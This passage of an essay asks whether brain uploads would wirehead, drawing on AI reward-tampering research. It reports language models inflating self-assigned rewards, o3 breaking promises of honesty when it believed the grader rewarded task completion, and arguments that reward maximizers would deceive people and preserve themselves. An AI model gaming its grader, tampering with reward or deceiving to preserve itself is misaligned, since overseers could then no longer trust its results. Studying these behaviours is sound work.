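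Much of Yampolskiy's case rests on how hard it is for an agent to predict the effects of changing itself. Defenders of goal preservation use the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want anyone killed. Yampolskiy replies that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to work it out. Even an agent that judged 99% of changes to itself correctly would make many mistakes, because a fast machine makes trillions of decisions a second.

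If each change carries an independent 1% risk of a mistake, the chance of making 100 changes without one is only about 37%. But very few of those trillions of decisions would involve rewriting the agent's goals. A careful agent could make few changes and test them on a copy first, and most mistakes would break something other than its reward. The argument is a good reason to expect accidents, but not wireheading in particular.

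He also suggests that an agent with a full understanding of its own design might conclude that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and swap its hard goals for easy ones. An agent with that aim would be hedonistic in Everitt's sense. But an agent can know why it was built without adopting its builder's purpose. People who learn that evolution shaped them to reproduce don't usually decide to have as many children as they can.

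*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls tampering with reward "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that aims to maximise it. Such an agent would have reason to deceive people and preserve itself long before it could tamper, because tampering would eventually bring it so much reward. This follows if the agent's aim is reward, but training an agent with rewards may not give it that aim.

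### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually does not become the agent's goal. In Turner's view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to it, whereas programmers often imagine it as a signal of how good an outcome is. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish, its tendency to look for it and its habit of putting it away. The robot may end up caring about rubbish, or about something that has no simple name. It need not care about the reward, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to seize control of it. Similarly, Anna did not crave her button until she had pressed it.

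Turner's point is strongest for systems that only repeat what worked. An agent that plans with a detailed model of the world could work out where its rewards come from, and training could then reinforce a plan to pursue them directly.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) ran a fairly direct test with language models. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In the first condition, an outside score of the model's answer determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect training. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

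When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, it soon received about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. With outside scoring, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral overgraded its arithmetic but still got 75% of it right.

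The models didn't have to form a plan to do any of this. Whenever one gave itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely. This is what Turner's account predicts, and it doesn't show that either model wanted reward. The summaries may also have been poor partly because their quality no longer affected the reward, so training didn't improve them. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not inflate their own grades, or might do so more subtly.

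Experiments on much smaller learners also suggest that a shortcut to reward can disrupt learning even when agents don't use it compulsively. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents could directly fill a "satisfaction" signal that was part of their reward. All 80 tampered with it, and in one version only 1 of 20 solved the task, compared with 20 of 20 when tampering was impossible. Yet the researchers calculated that the best possible strategy for one such setup was to tamper only once or twice and still reach the goal. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), 4 of 20 agents solved a task with the shortcut available and 20 of 20 without it. Late in training, agents with the shortcut used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing actions at random. These agents had failed to learn the task, but unlike Olds's rats, they weren't pressing compulsively.

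*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can come to aim at something like reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

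| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

By the later stage, the model's beliefs about the grader made a very large difference. They should have made little difference if training had only given the model fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn high rewards without having any concept of reward, but this one seems to have acquired the concept and acted on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The model also had no way of changing its reward, so nobody knows whether it would have.

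### Which of these agents a person resembles

People often act like the realistic agent. Hibbard, quoted by Yampolskiy, observes that most people avoid drugs they know would powerfully change how they judge their goals. For example, someone who wants their daughter to be safe would not usually take a pill that only made them believe she was.

Yampolskiy explains the exceptions by saying that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so someone with no great purpose has little reason to refuse. He considers a person with a goal they would never give up "wirehead proof". His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the woman with the dial is an awkward case for his view because wanting to stop wasn't enough to make her stop.

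In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about what is valuable, not as the mind's goal. For example, you might want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though you haven't tasted it. If people work like this, they should be able to discount a burst of reward that they know came from a button, since it isn't evidence about whether pressing the button is worthwhile.

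But people can still want a reward they know is worthless, like the cocaine users who favoured a button they called worthless. A person may therefore make plans like the agent that refuses to change its rule, while a more basic part of their brain learns from reward signals whatever their source. We can't tell from the theory of artificial agents which would control the person's behaviour, because each agent in the theory has only one way of deciding.

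## The argument that uploads would wirehead

People who predict that uploads would wirehead assume that the part of the brain that learns from reward would override the part that makes plans. Their prediction depends on five premises, and the evidence for these comes from very different sources.

| Premise | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. A faithful emulation keeps the human reward system | What "faithful" means |
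| 2. In software, anyone with access can change that system cheaply, precisely and reversibly | How computers work |
| 3. Some upload with write access will try stimulating itself | Arithmetic, and surveys of living people |
| 4. One trial makes it want another, until this displaces its other aims | Rats, mice, patients and drug users |
| 5. Nothing reliable stops the process | Drug users, and theories of artificial agents |

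Only premises 1 and 2 are directly about uploads. No person or animal has ever had write access to its own brain, so the rest of the argument extrapolates from findings about animals, patients and programs in other situations. Even if all five premises are true, they show only that some uploads would wirehead, and it would take much more to show that most would.

### An upload's drives and attachments

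An accurate emulation of Anna has her dopamine neurons, evaluating circuits and rules of plasticity. *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post about what rights uploads should have, likewise argues that an upload would have all the desires and drives of a human, whatever it runs on. Only a poor emulation would lack them. Eon's fly, for example, could not have learned to crave anything because its synapses never changed.

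The comparison with Olds's rats is closer for uploads than for some AI systems, because a copied human brain would have something like a reward signal. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that a rat pressing a bar for electric current is an exact parallel only to an agent that has a reward signal, and some designs for artificial agents don't have one.

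But the copy would also keep whatever makes people turn down heroin. It would love Anna's children, worry about what her friends thought and get bored with doing the same thing all day. The premise that the copy would keep Anna's psychology is nearly certain, but it supports both sides of the argument.

### Crude edits and careful ones

It is easy to change a number in a computer's memory, and to restore it if the old value was saved, but hard to know which number to change. An emulation of Anna would have about 170 trillion synapses, and none would be labelled with a trait such as patience with her brother. But her midbrain has only around half a million dopamine neurons, and biologists know where to find them, so the crude edit of making them all fire would be possible long before any careful one.

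A common objection is that brains adapt to constant stimulation. Drug users build up tolerance and need larger doses. Under the simple learning rule, Anna's expectations similarly climb towards the reward her button gives, so each press surprises her less. With a reward of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, her prediction error falls below 10 by the 23rd press and below 1 by the 45th. To keep the error at 100, she would have to raise the reward by 10 with each press, reaching 1,090 on the hundredth.

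A heroin user who keeps raising the dose to recover the first high may die of an overdose. An upload can't overdose like that, and it might not need to increase the stimulation at all, because its tolerance also depends on variables that it could edit. It could hold the number of receptors on its neurons constant, which might take a few lines of code. Or it could reset what it expects from the button before each press, but doing this without changing its other expectations would require detailed knowledge of the emulated brain.

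A crude edit could also fail because dopamine probably takes part in thinking. In the Numenta forum discussion *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests that people can't think straight during an intense high because the flood of dopamine interferes with the normal process. If every thought gets the maximum reward, reward no longer favours one thought over another. An upload that fixed its reward signal at the maximum might do nothing, unable to plan its next edit, until somebody restored it from a backup. Byrnes allows that an artificial agent might think clearly whatever its reward. Olds's rats evidently could, since they were still able to run a maze, but they received current in bursts of half a second or less.

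So it is safe to assume that editing would be easy and reversible, but not that it would be precise. The argument doesn't require precision, because a crude button that produces short bursts might well be enough.

### A hundred copies or a hundred years

Suppose someone makes 100 copies of Anna and gives all of them write access, and each has a 1% chance of trying the button. The chance that none of them tries it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one does is

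1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 1,000 copies, it is 99.996%. In a large population of uploads, then, somebody will almost certainly try.

The typical upload still has only a 1% chance of trying. On average, one of the 100 copies would press the button, and there is about a 92% chance that no more than two would.

The calculation also assumes that the copies decide independently, but copies of one person would start with the same memories and temptations. If they all made the same choice, there would be a 1% chance that all 100 tried the button and a 99% chance that none did. If their choices were only partly alike, the chance that at least one tried it would be between 1% and 63%, and it would rise as their lives diverged.

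The argument is stronger when it relies on how long an upload lives rather than on how many uploads there are. If a single upload has a 1% chance of first trying the button in any given year, its chance of having tried it is also 63% within a century, and 99.996% within a thousand years. This version applies to the typical upload, at least if it lives as long as people who want to upload tend to hope. But it assumes that the risk never falls. Someone who has turned down cigarettes for 40 years is much less likely than a teenager to start smoking tomorrow, and many uploads would presumably also become less likely to try the button the longer they had refused it.

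An upload might also stimulate itself without deciding to wirehead. Byrnes suggests that an artificial agent might alter its reward by mistake, out of curiosity, or because it is confused about the consequences. People are also often casual about changes to their own minds. Byrnes remarks that reading a philosophy book defending nihilism could conceivably stop him caring about his family, and that people still read such books because their book club has picked one.

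### Naive learners and informed adults

Byrnes nevertheless thinks an agent that understands what the button does may leave it alone. He contrasts a "baby" artificial agent, which learns as a brain does but knows nothing yet, with an "adult" one. A baby with easy access to its own reward will trigger it straight away and do nothing else afterwards. The adult already wants other things by the time it learns that it can do this.

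His example is an agent that receives a reward whenever it earns money. Early in its life, it learns that earning money leads to reward. Much later, it discovers that its reward is a number stored at a particular address in its memory. Money and the number at that address predict its past rewards equally well. But the agent was already predicting those rewards correctly, so there is no prediction error, and without an error nothing attaches any value to the address. (This is the same effect as in the blocking experiments on rats.)

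If the agent changed the number directly, it would get a reward without earning any money. This would produce a large error, and from then on the agent would want to change the number again. But until it has done so once, it has no particular wish to. If it foresees that it would stop earning money afterwards, it has a good reason not to change the number.

Byrnes was writing about AI, but his argument applies unusually well to uploads because he modelled his agents on the brain. An upload of an adult is an informed adult from the moment it wakes. Anna's copy would have decades of learned attachments and would probably have read about the rats. An upload of a small child would be much closer to the baby.

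Knowing about wireheading doesn't remove all temptation to do it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, all else being equal) from a strong one (being willing to do anything to get it). Roughly, nearly everyone has the weak drive, since people would like to feel better, but hardly anyone has the strong one. Everitt and colleagues argue that it would be hard to keep a very intelligent agent from working out how to modify itself, so it is more reliable to make one that doesn't want to. Most people already don't want to wirehead, though some might change their minds when they are miserable.

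All of this protects an upload only until it first wireheads, after which it may resist stopping. Byrnes imagines that someone with a family would be horrified at the thought of neglecting them to wirehead, but that someone already addicted to wireheading might be just as horrified at the thought of stopping for the sake of a family.

The evidence is much less clear on how often a first press would lead to addiction. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. About 60% of the Geneva mice kept seeking dopamine stimulation despite shocks, but they had practised beforehand and had little else to do, and many of the mice stopped even after that practice. These findings support a serious risk from repeated use, but not the claim that a single press would be enough to ruin anyone.

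### Rewards that depend on beliefs

In an essay on animals and AI, Tomasik (2014) gives another reason why an agent might decline to wirehead. Some rewards come from raw signals. A convincing artificial sweetener tastes good because it activates the same circuit as sugar. Other rewards depend on what an agent believes about the world, such as whether its children are well. If the agent wants its children to be well, and not just to feel that they are, it has no reason to fake the belief.

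Tomasik writes a parent's aims as a weighted sum, for example:

utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose Anna's happiness is 6 and each of her two children's is 8. She is considering an edit that would raise her happiness to 10 and make her believe that each child's was 10 as well. But she would stop paying attention to her children, and each child's happiness would actually fall to 2.

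| | Anna | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| With the edit, as she judges it beforehand | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| With the edit, as she would judge it afterwards | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

If an upload judges wireheading before trying it, she refuses, as Everitt's realistic agent would. Tomasik makes much the same distinction between agents that wirehead and agents that don't.

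Anna would accept the edit if it could make her happy enough. If it raised her own happiness to 100, the total would be 102 even by the values she holds before the edit, and under this formula she would abandon her children. Many parents would refuse however happy the edit would make them, but then a simple weighted sum doesn't describe what they care about.

Tomasik also explains why animals rarely fake their beliefs. The brain has no wires running from its control centres to the connections that store beliefs, so an animal running from a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. An upload with write access could fake the belief as well as the taste, if it knew which synapses to edit, and only its not wanting to would prevent it.

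### The experience machine

The nearest thing to evidence about what people would choose is a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While plugged in, you would think it was really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this as a sign that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

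Most people do refuse. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 84% of participants given Nozick's scenario were against plugging in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick’s experience machine* (2018), which used a shorter version, 71% were against plugging in. The 16% and 29% who weren't against it are still far more than the 1% in the copying example.

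It is also unclear whether people who refuse do so because they value reality. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account of his scenario, a stranger comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks if you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three versions of the scenario to 72 American undergraduates, 24 per version.

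| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

About half the students stayed in the machine when no prison was waiting for them, though large majorities should have unplugged if contact with reality mattered most to people. The gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, a preference for whatever life one already has. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also warns that this kind of bias may distort people's answers to Nozick. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds that people may be avoiding risk, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find their time there meaningful.

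The reversed scenario is flawed too, because unplugging would mean losing everyone you had ever known, and some students may have stayed for the sake of their friends. Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Responses were fairly evenly divided, and Weijers concludes that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

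Hindriks and Douven compared the experience machine with two less drastic options, a pill that gave similar experiences and a pill that improved a person's overall functioning. People were more willing to take the pills than to enter the machine. An upload's option might seem even less drastic, since it would only involve changing a setting.

These figures don't estimate how many uploads would wirehead. The participants were living people answering a questionnaire, and they were asked about the experience machine, which differs from wireheading. Someone in the machine seems to write a novel, and their reward system responds to it in the usual way, whereas wireheading would produce the reward without the simulated novel. People who would accept a wonderful simulated life might find a bare reward signal much less attractive.

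The surveys do show that refusal is less firm than it looks. If people refuse the machine largely because they are attached to the life they have, that attachment might be weaker in someone who has just been uploaded and has already lost that life. Once an upload had been pressing the button for a month, status quo bias would also favour continuing.

### Pain, dull work and one per cent a day

An upload might drift into wireheading through a series of edits that each seemed reasonable. Whether any one edit counts as wireheading depends on whether the upload produces its reward signal directly and whether this displaces its other aims.

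Suppose Anna's copy inherits her back pain and turns it down. The pain no longer warns of anything, because the upload has no spine to injure. Relief is rewarding, so the upload might learn to use the setting more readily. But once the pain is gone, there is nothing more to relieve, so this isn't wireheading. It may even have the opposite effect, by letting the upload return to its friends and work. The danger is that while adjusting its pain, the upload might discover a setting that gives pleasure, as Portenoy's patient did with a stimulator meant for pain.

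Suppose the upload has a boring job checking invoices, and edits its evaluating circuit so that finding a mistake feels as good as solving a crossword clue. The reward still depends on finding mistakes. If the upload came to prefer invoices to its children, that would be a disaster, but the upload would be more like an extreme workaholic than a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. The edit would be closer to wireheading if the circuit rewarded opening an invoice, which takes no effort, and closer still if it rewarded imagining one.

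Raising its mood by 1% a day is the hardest case. If each rise is 1% of the previous day's level, its mood doubles in 70 days and is almost 38 times as high after a year. It is unclear what being 38 times as happy would mean, and real neurons would reach their limits first. Suppose mood runs from 0 to 10 and Anna's copy starts at 5. Seeing a friend adds 1 and staring at a wall adds nothing, so it prefers the friend by 6 to 5. By day 70 its mood is 10 and can't go higher, so the friend and the wall both feel like a 10. An equal rise for everything preserves its preferences only while its mood is below the maximum.

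The first day's edit plainly isn't wireheading, but if a year later the upload has stopped seeing anyone and attends only to the setting, it is plainly wireheading by then. The wireheading need not have begun on a particular day, just as there needn't be a particular glass of wine that makes someone an alcoholic.

Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the exocortex proposal, describes this route in *Technology will destroy human nature*. Permanent bliss seems unappealing now, he writes, but on a bad day you might edit your brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then no longer seems so bad, and you edit your brain a little more. The option is always available, and you envy the people who are never unhappy. Sotala's argument covers anyone able to change their own desires, not only uploads. He discusses uploads separately, as minds that someone could copy.

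This is a serious reply to Byrnes and Tomasik, because the informed adult declines by comparing the end result with what they value now, and nobody makes that comparison when the change comes in small steps. Suppose each day's edit reduces the time Anna's copy spends with friends by 1%. The copy would refuse a single edit that halved that time, but 69 of the daily edits would also halve it. A careful upload could ask where the whole series was heading, but it would need to keep asking after each edit had slightly changed how it judged the answer.

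Sotala assumes that feeling better makes people want to feel better still, but it might instead make them want this less. People who recover from depression on medication don't usually keep asking for larger doses, and Stein and Ray's rats didn't keep turning up their current. The German patient's doctors refused his request to be a little happier, so we don't know whether he would have asked again. A slide into wireheading is plausible, but there is hardly any direct evidence for or against it, because nobody has let a person make a long series of such changes.

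### Whether anything would stop it

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, claim that wireheading "is not self-limiting" and pushes the addict towards life-threatening behaviour. They were writing about biological people with access to cheap drugs and brain stimulators. Their best human evidence is the case of Portenoy's patient, which they describe as only partial stimulation of the reward system. Their animal evidence is weaker than it appears, because they cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper as evidence that rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they starved. That experiment used electric current, and the lever worked for only three hours a day.

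Some animals do limit themselves, as Valenstein and Beer's rats did. Tomasik thinks evolution has favoured boredom and diminishing returns partly because an animal without them might exploit a single source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. A faithful emulation would inherit these limits along with the cravings. So an upload that installed a reward button but changed nothing else about itself would still get tired and bored, and would probably stop to eat.

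But an upload with write access could turn these brakes off, and might do so for innocent reasons, such as finishing a piece of work. The premise therefore depends on a second decision, to remove the brakes. An upload might make that decision before it touched its reward signal, or during a craving. A decision made during a craving isn't far-fetched, since Portenoy's patient tampered with her device to get more current.

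Other people could intervene if they noticed. One participant in the Numenta discussion observes that serious drug addicts rarely imprison their families to stop them interfering. They hide the addiction instead, which is much easier. Byrnes replies that addicts still have ordinary human motives, including a strong one not to kill their friends, and that an artificial agent might not. A faithful upload would have these motives, so it would be much less dangerous to others than the wireheading machines that worry AI researchers. But it might hide its habit as well as any addict, especially if pressing the button left no physical signs such as needle marks or a smell.

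Africa and Ting argue that AI systems need designs in which they don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. An upload with full write access to its own emulation would control its reward signals. Whether anything reliably stops it from wireheading therefore depends less on psychology than on who holds the access and what safeguards come with it.

### From some uploads to most of them

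A rough calculation shows how far apart the weak and strong conclusions are. Suppose 10% of uploads try the button, 60% of those become compulsive, as the mice did, and half of the compulsive ones escape everything that might stop them. Then the share that ends up wireheading is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%.

With a guess of 3% for each upload's chance of wireheading, the chance that at least one of 100 uploads deciding independently would wirehead is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

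The share of uploads who wirehead would rise from 3% to a majority only if several things went wrong together. Nearly every upload would have to try the button eventually, which could happen if they lived for a thousand years and the temptation never faded. That alone would raise the share to 30%. If nothing stopped those who became compulsive users, it would reach 60%. But this estimate assumes that people with friends and children are as susceptible as caged mice with a lever, and that every compulsion is permanent, although an upload might recover.

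## Safeguards, selection and control by others

The woman with the dial couldn't keep to the limits she asked for. An upload could limit itself more firmly by giving up access to its own reward settings, or by leaving a saved copy of itself with instructions to step in. But anyone else who controls the settings could use them for their own ends.

### Locks, delays and limits

The simplest safeguard is to deny an upload write access to its own emulation. Anna then couldn't press a reward button, just as a living person can't rewire their own midbrain. She also couldn't make useful edits, such as reducing phantom back pain. Someone else would have to make them, and she would depend on that person's honesty and judgement.

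Anna could reduce this dependence by dividing access among several people. Suppose every edit needs the agreement of three out of five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But a technician with full control of the computers might not need the keys, because the machine has to read Anna's settings to run her.

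If Anna keeps her access, she could impose a delay of, say, 30 days between requesting an edit and getting it. Some cravings would pass in that time, as they did in Olds's first rat, but Pascoli's mice still went back to the lever after 30 days. An upload could also pause itself for the month and wake up, as far as it could tell, a moment after making the request. The delay should therefore count only the time the upload experiences. Counting clock time would also make the delay far too long for a fast upload. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagined some that run about 260 times as fast as people, for whom 30 days would feel like 21 years.

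Anna could also commit herself in advance by instructing the keyholders never to let her raise her reward signal directly, whatever she says later. Gamblers do something similar when they ask a casino to ban them. But the commitment would bind her even if it were a mistake, for example if her emulation were severely depressed and no other treatment were available. She could allow an exception for illness, but an emulation that craved a higher reward signal would then have a reason to claim to be ill.

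A limit on the size of each change is easy to evade by making many small ones, so the limit has to apply to the total distance from a fixed starting point. Choosing what to measure is also hard. Anna's half a million dopamine neurons are only about 0.0006% of her total, so a rule that no edit may touch more than 0.001% of her neurons would allow even the crudest reward button while forbidding a harmless adjustment to her eyesight. Measuring behaviour instead, such as how much time she spends with friends, would detect the button, but it would also flag ordinary changes such as falling in love or taking up the piano.

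### Asking an earlier copy

Suppose Anna saves a copy of herself every year. Before she makes a large edit, the keyholders could wake an old copy, show it how she lives now and ask it whether the edit should go ahead. This is the best answer to Sotala's worry about small steps, because a copy from ten years ago would judge the whole series of changes by what Anna valued before it began.

The old copy would also lack ten years of experience. At 20, Anna might have vetoed a life she was glad to have at 40. A more recent copy would know more, but it might have drifted too. Waking five copies from the same day would add little, since they would share the same blind spots. Copies that had lived separate lives since then would give more independent opinions, but they might be unkind. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

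If a copy keeps running after it has voted, there is another Anna who needs an income and somewhere to live. If the keyholders switch it off, it has good reason to object.

### Restoring a backup

If Anna starts wireheading anyway, her friends could restore her from a backup made before she began. But the wireheaded Anna may say she is perfectly happy and wants them to leave her alone.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with that of real ones. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, he thinks it best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. If the same applies to emulated people, deleting the wireheaded Anna looks like killing an addict. Nobody would accept that as a treatment for addiction, even if the addict had a healthy twin.

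Hanson expects successful uploads to regard the end of a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since they would lose only what had happened since the last backup. But he predicts this attitude because it would help uploads prosper, which is no reason to think it is correct. The attitude is also much more plausible when the copy has existed for an hour than when it has existed for ten years.

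Anna's friends could also pause her and start the backup, although a pause that nobody plans to end is hardly different from deletion. They could restore only the synapses behind the compulsion, if anyone could identify them, and leave the rest of her memories alone. Or they could suppress the craving for a week and then ask her again. If she still preferred wireheading, overruling her would be much harder to justify. If she was relieved that it had stopped, they would have done roughly what Portenoy's patient kept asking her family to do. Overruling her is easiest to defend if she asked for it in advance and the treatment leaves her alive and able to decide again.

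### Why wireheads might stay rare

Even if the safeguards often failed, there might be few wireheads because nobody would pay to copy them. Hanson doesn't mention wireheading, but the argument follows from his account of an economy of uploads. He imagines a contract lawyer who will let someone copy her as long as the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or training, and it can borrow the money for its hardware. Investors therefore keep paying for copies until lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest that any capable upload will accept. A large share of contract lawyers may then be copies of her.

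In other trades too, uploads that spend money on what Hanson calls "frills", which don't make them more productive, end up with a shrinking share of the wealth over many rounds of copying. Wireheading is an extreme example, because a wirehead does no work, so it can't repay its loan and loses its hardware.

Copying workers wouldn't by itself make them more resistant to wireheading. If every upload has a 3% chance of wireheading in each round, so does every new copy, and 3% of the workforce drops out each round however large it grows. Selection works only if the uploads differ in their risk. Suppose half the workers are copies of Anna, with a 3% risk per round, and half are copies of Ben, with a 0.1% risk. If employers copy all remaining workers at the same rate, Anna's share of the workforce falls from 50% to about 5% after 100 rounds.

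Selection would remove only the edits that interfere with work. An upload that got a burst of reward for every contract it finished might do very well. The survivors would also have lost most of what wireheading threatens. Hanson expects them to give up leisure that doesn't pay for itself, and thinks even children would usually be a poor investment.

The argument also doesn't apply to an upload that doesn't need to earn a living. Hanson himself suggests that someone with varied investments could stop working and still grow richer, and could live more or less forever by uploading and not making copies. Many people who hope to upload want something like this. At first, few could afford it. If an emulation needs 37,500 chips and each costs $2 an hour, Anna would have to pay about $660 million a year. But if the price fell a thousandfold, $22 million invested at 3% above inflation would support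 her indefinitely. A wirehead could live on even less, since it wouldn't need a simulated city and could run slowly.

Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, and he says the upload era would end once such AI became cheap enough to compete. If AI comes first, as now seems likely, there may be few jobs for uploads. They would then live on savings or public support, and selection would hardly affect them.

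### Redesigning mood

Since the 1990s the philosopher David Pearce has proposed that people re-engineer their moods to vary between degrees of happiness instead of between happiness and misery. A person with such moods would still prefer a friend's company to staring at a wall, but even staring at the wall would feel good.

Raising a person's usual mood could work as a safeguard, because someone who is already happy has less need to stimulate themselves. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* claims that people with electrodes in their pleasure centres feel compelled to use them when they are suffering, but can hold off when they already feel good. Portenoy's patient, who was in chronic pain, fits this claim. But surgeons have hardly ever put such electrodes into people who were well, so there are few cases to compare with hers.

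Gómez-Emilsson thinks even sustained happiness can be a trap if it is all of one kind. He distinguishes fast euphoria (excitement, or the effect of stimulants), slow euphoria (a massage, or opioids) and spiritual euphoria, which concerns a person's view of life as a whole. The fast kind is especially risky because it reinforces whatever the person is doing. People on methamphetamine, for example, may repeat a single task for tens of hours.

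In his design, each kind of happiness wears off with use and makes the next kind easier to reach. He invents a couple, Leona and Link, who are full of energy in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They always feel wonderful but never want to stay in one state for long.

It isn't clear that such people would respond well to events. Suppose Anna's mood runs from 0 to 10, and the redesign compresses it into the range from 7 to 10. Seeing a friend used to feel like a 6 and staring at a wall like a 5, but now they feel like 8.8 and 8.5. If her mood also varies randomly by half a point, she may no longer notice the 0.3-point difference. An upload might be able to raise the maximum instead of compressing the range, but someone would have to understand the circuits well enough to avoid disrupting anything else. The daily cycle could also interfere with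 responses to events, for example if a child fell ill during the mystical part of the afternoon.

Pearce answers that a drop from great happiness to lesser happiness could serve the purpose that pain and worry serve now. People who are cheerful by temperament offer some support for this, since they enjoy life most of the time and still look after their children. But they can also feel pain and fear, so they don't show that anyone could manage without either.

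Critics often compare Pearce's proposal to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps everyone contented and obedient. Pearce replies that Huxley's drug makes people shallow, and that a better design need not do so. Others object that someone who feels fine at a friend's funeral has lost something, however well she behaves. Pearce could say that she might still miss her friend without being miserable, but for many people misery is part of missing someone.

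### Someone else at the controls

Write access to Anna's reward system would be more dangerous if someone else had it than if she did. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change it, or copy it without its knowledge. Hanson imagines pirates stealing one copy of an upload, after which millions of copies are tortured into working as slaves.

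A thief might not need torture to make Anna work. If he set her prediction error to 100 each time she finished checking an invoice, she would soon want to check invoices more than anything else. This could displace her other aims as thoroughly as wireheading, though it wouldn't be wireheading because she wouldn't be producing the signal herself.

The thief could also keep restarting Anna from the same saved state until he found a way to persuade her. A human captive would learn from the first few attempts and become suspicious, but Anna would remember none of them. If the thief had 500 different approaches, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be over 99%. He could then make as many copies as he liked of the Anna who had agreed.

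In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risks depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. Secure computers would also make it safer to publish the methods and software openly, which they tentatively favour. Even a rare security failure could be terrible for an individual upload, because the loss can't be refunded like stolen money and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the stolen mind.

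Good security doesn't protect an upload from its lawful owner. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child would have a hidden device in its body that let Balthasar change its moods and personality or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but he should refuse if people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, whether he should accept depends on which institutions would restrain him.

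Chomanski favours several competing institutions over one central authority, because an upload is less vulnerable if it can get what it needs from more than one source. This might mean a right to move between hosting companies. That would help against a bad host, but any company that had run Anna could have kept a copy of her.

An owner may also want control for a respectable reason. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers want to be sure that she won't harm humanity. The makers put her in fake worlds, offer her chances to escape and erase her memory when she makes the wrong choice. They induce stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until the thoughts stop. For office work, they keep resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday.

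Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which this wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the destruction of many earlier versions of her. They argue that making a digital mind safe can conflict with treating it well, because many of the obvious ways to make it safe would be serious wrongs if done to a human. They don't claim that Emma's case is typical.

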